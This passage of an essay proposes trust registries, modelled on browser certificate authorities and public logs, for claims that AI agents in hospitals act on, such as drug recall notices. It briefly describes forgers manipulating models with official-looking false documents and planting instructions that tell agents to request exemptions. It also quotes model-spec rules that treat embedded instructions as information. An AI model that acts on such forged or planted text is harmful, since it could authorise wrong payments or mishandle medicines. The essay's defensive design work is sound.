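| Public finds out | 27–29 August, after a user in Iran posts a browser warning | 13 July, from the issuer's report |
| Keepers act | Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple drop the issuer between 29 August and 9 September | Chrome due to refuse certificates logged after 30 September |
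| Effect on customers | Sites need new certificates at once | New certificates come from another company, and old ones last until they expire |

DigiNotar cancelled the false certificates it could find in July, but the intruder had deleted some of its records. Its checking service made this worse because it used a negative list of cancelled certificates, so it returned "good" when a browser checked a certificate that DigiNotar had no record of issuing. On 1 September, the service switched to a positive list and returned "revoked" for any unknown certificate.

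Dropping an issuer at once can do harm too. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the disruption to Dutch public services. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports that the company went bankrupt that September. When Google doubts an issuer's competence but not its existing certificates, it now prefers to set a cut-off date for new ones. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced one for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, citing repeated failures and unkept promises to improve. A claim registry could set a similar date for a laboratory whose standards had slipped, but not for one that had invented its data.

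### Public logs need readers

The DigiNotar break-in led engineers to create Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can read the logs, and their operators can only add to them. Each addition changes a short fingerprint of the whole log, so anyone who kept an older fingerprint can detect a deleted entry. The owner of a web address can use the logs to see a false certificate issued for it, though the logs don't stop an issuer from making one.

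That only works if the owner checks. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian issuer, made 12 certificates without permission for an address that belongs to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Fina said they were internal tests. The first dates from February 2024, but Cloudflare noticed only in September 2025, after strangers pointed them out. Cloudflare runs a service that warns customers about such certificates, but it did not raise alerts for numerical addresses, and Cloudflare had left alerts off for some of its own names because they produced too much noise.

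Microsoft's list included Fina, but Apple's, Mozilla's and Chrome's did not, so having several keepers limited the exposure. According to the specialist blog Unmitigated Risk, Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates. A keeper gains little by listing a source that hardly anyone uses, yet takes on the full risk that it will fail.

### What carries over to claims

Registries for AI agents could adopt the shared database, the separate decisions, the cut-off dates and the logs. *ANS v2* (2026), a proposal for a directory of agents, already includes such a log of every change to an agent's entry. A hospital might also add its own laboratory to its copy of a registry, just as companies can add issuers to the lists on their own computers.

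But the question is easier for browsers, because it is about who controls a web address. An issuer can test this by asking the applicant to put a file there. The address's owner also knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one. Similarly, a drug regulator knows which recall notices it signed and could watch a log for forgeries.

Nobody is in that position with a contested scientific claim. A log of the advice to keep peanuts from infants would have recorded who added the advice and when, but it couldn't have revealed that the advice was wrong, because no one knew that yet. Several keepers can expose carelessness and favouritism in medicine, but they can't replace a trial. They might also disagree for good reasons, and then an agent needs a rule for choosing between them, as it does with the forked vaccine rules.

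### Comparing one registry with another

A signature shows that nobody has altered an entry, but not whether a registry is withholding entries or giving different signed answers to different people. *Multi-Source Corroboration for AI Agent Discovery* (Chandra, 2026), an Internet-Draft dated 27 August, addresses both problems for directories of AI agents. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted.

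Suppose the hospital's agent wants to contact a wholesaler's ordering agent that should be in three directories. Under the draft, it would:

1. Ask each directory, if possible from more than one country or network. It records each answer as "present", "absent" or "error". A directory that times out has asserted nothing, so the agent leaves it out of the comparison.
2. Reduce each "present" answer to a few comparable fields, such as the ordering agent's address and public key, and ignore any signed value that it can't verify.
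3. Compare the answers. If two directories list the ordering agent and the third says it doesn't exist, the finding is an omission. If one directory gives different keys to callers in Germany and the United States, the finding is equivocation.
4. Treat the finding as "suspected", and "confirmed" only if it persists beyond a fixed waiting period, since honest directories take time to copy changes from each other.
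5. Sign a record of the result, including when everything agrees. With fewer than two usable answers, the result is "insufficient".

A directory's operator may have a lawful reason to vary its answers by region and can declare this in advance. The record then includes the declaration, but the finding remains. The rule that errors don't count as omissions is sensible, since otherwise every network fault would look like an omission. But an operator could exploit it to hide an entry by faking a timeout.

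If applied to claims, this method could catch a captured keeper that quietly dropped a rival's drug or showed inspectors a different list. The registries would first need shared fields for the patients, the dose and the outcome, because a claim such as "beta-blockers help before surgery", unlike a batch number such as "H2207", can mean different things in different registries. They would also have to distinguish claims they had rejected from those they had never assessed, instead of treating both as "absent". The waiting period would be harder to set too, since directories may update within hours while guideline panels can take years.

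The sources would also have to be independent. After the first DECREASE trial, several US bodies recommended beta-blockers before surgery, so an agent comparing their lists would have found agreement. Three registries whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.5 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of votes. Each registry should therefore list the studies behind each entry, so that an agent can see when several registries rely on the same trial.

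### Leaving the judgement to the model

Another option is to have no registry and let the model weigh the evidence. AI companies already ask their models to do this in conversation. Anthropic's constitution asks its Claude models "to follow the evidence where it leads", and accepts that this can mean "disagreeing with experts". OpenAI's Model Spec asks its models to describe significant views, "particularly those supported by reliable evidence". Both documents also tell models to treat instructions inside an email or web page as information, not orders. Neither makes official approval a condition for believing a claim.

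A model can evaluate claims that no registry keeper has considered, and it may detect when a listed claim conflicts with newer evidence. Marchal and colleagues would base trust in such agents on demonstrated competence, on whether others can test and refute the agents' claims, and on good habits of inquiry.

Recent tests found weaknesses in how models handled conflicting information. In 2026 Jakob Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models conflicting statements from different sources. The models generally showed a reasonable preference for governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse it. In 2025 Han Wang and colleagues mixed correct documents with ambiguous, false and irrelevant ones. The best standard method they tried, using Meta's Llama 3.3, gave exactly the right set of answers about a third of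 the time.

Forgers could exploit AI models' greater tendency to accept false claims that look official by copying the format of a reliable source. Mahmud Omar and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 that 20 models accepted about 32% of the false medical claims they were shown. The figure was about 47% when the claim appeared in a realistic hospital discharge note and 9% when it came from Reddit.

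Newer models would probably do better on all three tests. But if 40% of recall emails are genuine and a forger can copy them perfectly, even the best possible reader, judging by the text alone, will be only 40% sure that an email is genuine.

The model can still help decide what to check and refer doubtful claims to a person, as long as its confidence alone never lets it act on a claim that isn't in the registry. A forged document could then waste a pharmacist's time but couldn't authorise a payment. If the model refers too many claims, though, people may start approving everything.

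### Six rules and what they cost

The first rule is to publish how often each type of claim is true, instead of a yes or no, so that users can apply their own thresholds. These rates are hard to measure. If a keeper checks 100 notices from a source and 95 are correct, the margin of error is about four percentage points, and many claim types won't produce 100 checkable cases. If a figure is a panel's guess, the keeper should label it as one.

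The threshold should also depend on whether the agent can undo the action. Suppose the hospital has already locked a batch. Destroying it saves $500 in storage if the recall is genuine and wastes $30,000 if it isn't. By the earlier formula, the agent should be more than 98% sure the recall is genuine before destroying the batch, even though a 1% chance might justify locking it. Hospitals would have to estimate such costs for each action, which is tedious and easy to get wrong.

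Entries should expire. Browser makers have come to rely on expiry because cancelling a certificate works badly. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that checks for cancellation can time out, attackers can block them, and lists of cancelled certificates can approach 100 megabytes. An expired certificate stops working even if no cancellation arrives. According to Unmitigated Risk, the maximum life of a certificate has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. Issuers' keys can last longer, up to 15 years under Google and Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*.

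A registry could likewise let a recall notice expire after a day and the regulator's listing after a year. Software can renew a website's certificate by testing control of the address again, but renewing a medical claim takes experts. Reviewing 1,000 entries a year at 20 hours each would take about 12 full-time staff. If the reviewers fell behind, a strict expiry rule would block sound claims. It would be safer to downgrade overdue entries to "check first" and to reserve continuous review, as in living guidelines, for claims that change quickly.

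Publishing a registry's reasons and changes lets outsiders find mistakes. Before Mozilla's planned removals in April 2026, Wilson's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* listed each affected certificate with any replacement and invited questions. A claim registry could also publish the studies it relied on and any requests from companies or officials. This openness would also help forgers, who could look for the weakest accepted source, and lobbyists, who would know which argument to attack. As Cloudflare found, people may not read a long log unless they are paid to.

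Appeals should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. Google makes decisions about Chrome's list at its "sole discretion", which lets it act fast, but a rejected issuer has to argue with the people who rejected it. A new reviewer could study the evidence before seeing the first decision, to avoid being swayed by it. In a narrow field, it may be hard to find a second set of experts with no stake in the result. Companies could appeal repeatedly to wear the keeper down, so a second appeal should require new evidence.

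The last rule lets a few agents act on unlisted claims under supervision. The treatment in the earlier example works for 80% of patients, but the keeper believes it works for 50% and requires 60%. If 50 patients received it, the chance that 30 or fewer would improve is about one in a thousand, so the keeper would almost certainly discover its mistake. If the treatment worked for only half of patients, there would be about a 6% chance that more than 30 would improve, and that result would mislead the keeper.

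Some patients in a trial of an unlisted treatment may do worse than they would have on the listed one. Because the trial is an experiment on people, it needs their consent, approval from an ethics committee and a comparison group. Testing an unlisted supplier with a $50 order would be simpler. For either kind of trial, the registry's keeper should choose the cases at random, because if agents could request exemptions, forgers would instruct them to do so.

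### The recall email again

These rules would turn the pharmacy's part of the registry into something like this (all the details are invented):

| Claim type | How often true | What an agent may do alone | Entry expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall notice signed by the regulator | 99.8% | Lock the batch, but not destroy it | After a year |
| Recall mentioned in an unsigned email | 40% | Hold the batch for two hours if there is other stock | After three months |
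| Nurse's report of a cloudy vial | Not yet known | Set that vial aside for a pharmacist, in randomly chosen wards | After 200 reports |

The email about batch H2207 arrives at 7:40, while the regulator's feed is down. The city hospital has plenty of stock, so its agent holds the batch for two hours. The remote hospital has only this batch, and 40% is far below its threshold of 75%, so its agent leaves the drug available and calls a pharmacist.

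The feed comes back at 8:05 with a signed notice for H2207. Both agents check the signature and request the same notice through a second network, in case someone is tampering with the first. The city hospital's agent turns its hold into a lock. The remote hospital's agent does the same once the pharmacist has arranged to borrow stock. Neither agent buys from the supplier named in the email, because each order needs its own attestations.

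If the email had been a hoax, the feed would have shown no recall, and the hold would have lapsed automatically by 9:40. The agents would have reported the outcome, and the keeper would have lowered the 40% slightly. A nurse who notices a cloudy vial in one of the chosen wards can have it set aside, and after 200 inspections the keeper will know how reliable such reports are.

The design still can't catch every error immediately. Suppose batch H2270 is contaminated, but a clerk at the regulator types H2207 in the notice. The signature is valid and both networks return the same notice, so every hospital locks the wrong batch. A pharmacist who compares the notice with the maker's letter could appeal, and a second official could correct the notice within hours. The hospitals could then release H2207, since no agent had destroyed it, but some patients might already have received H2270.
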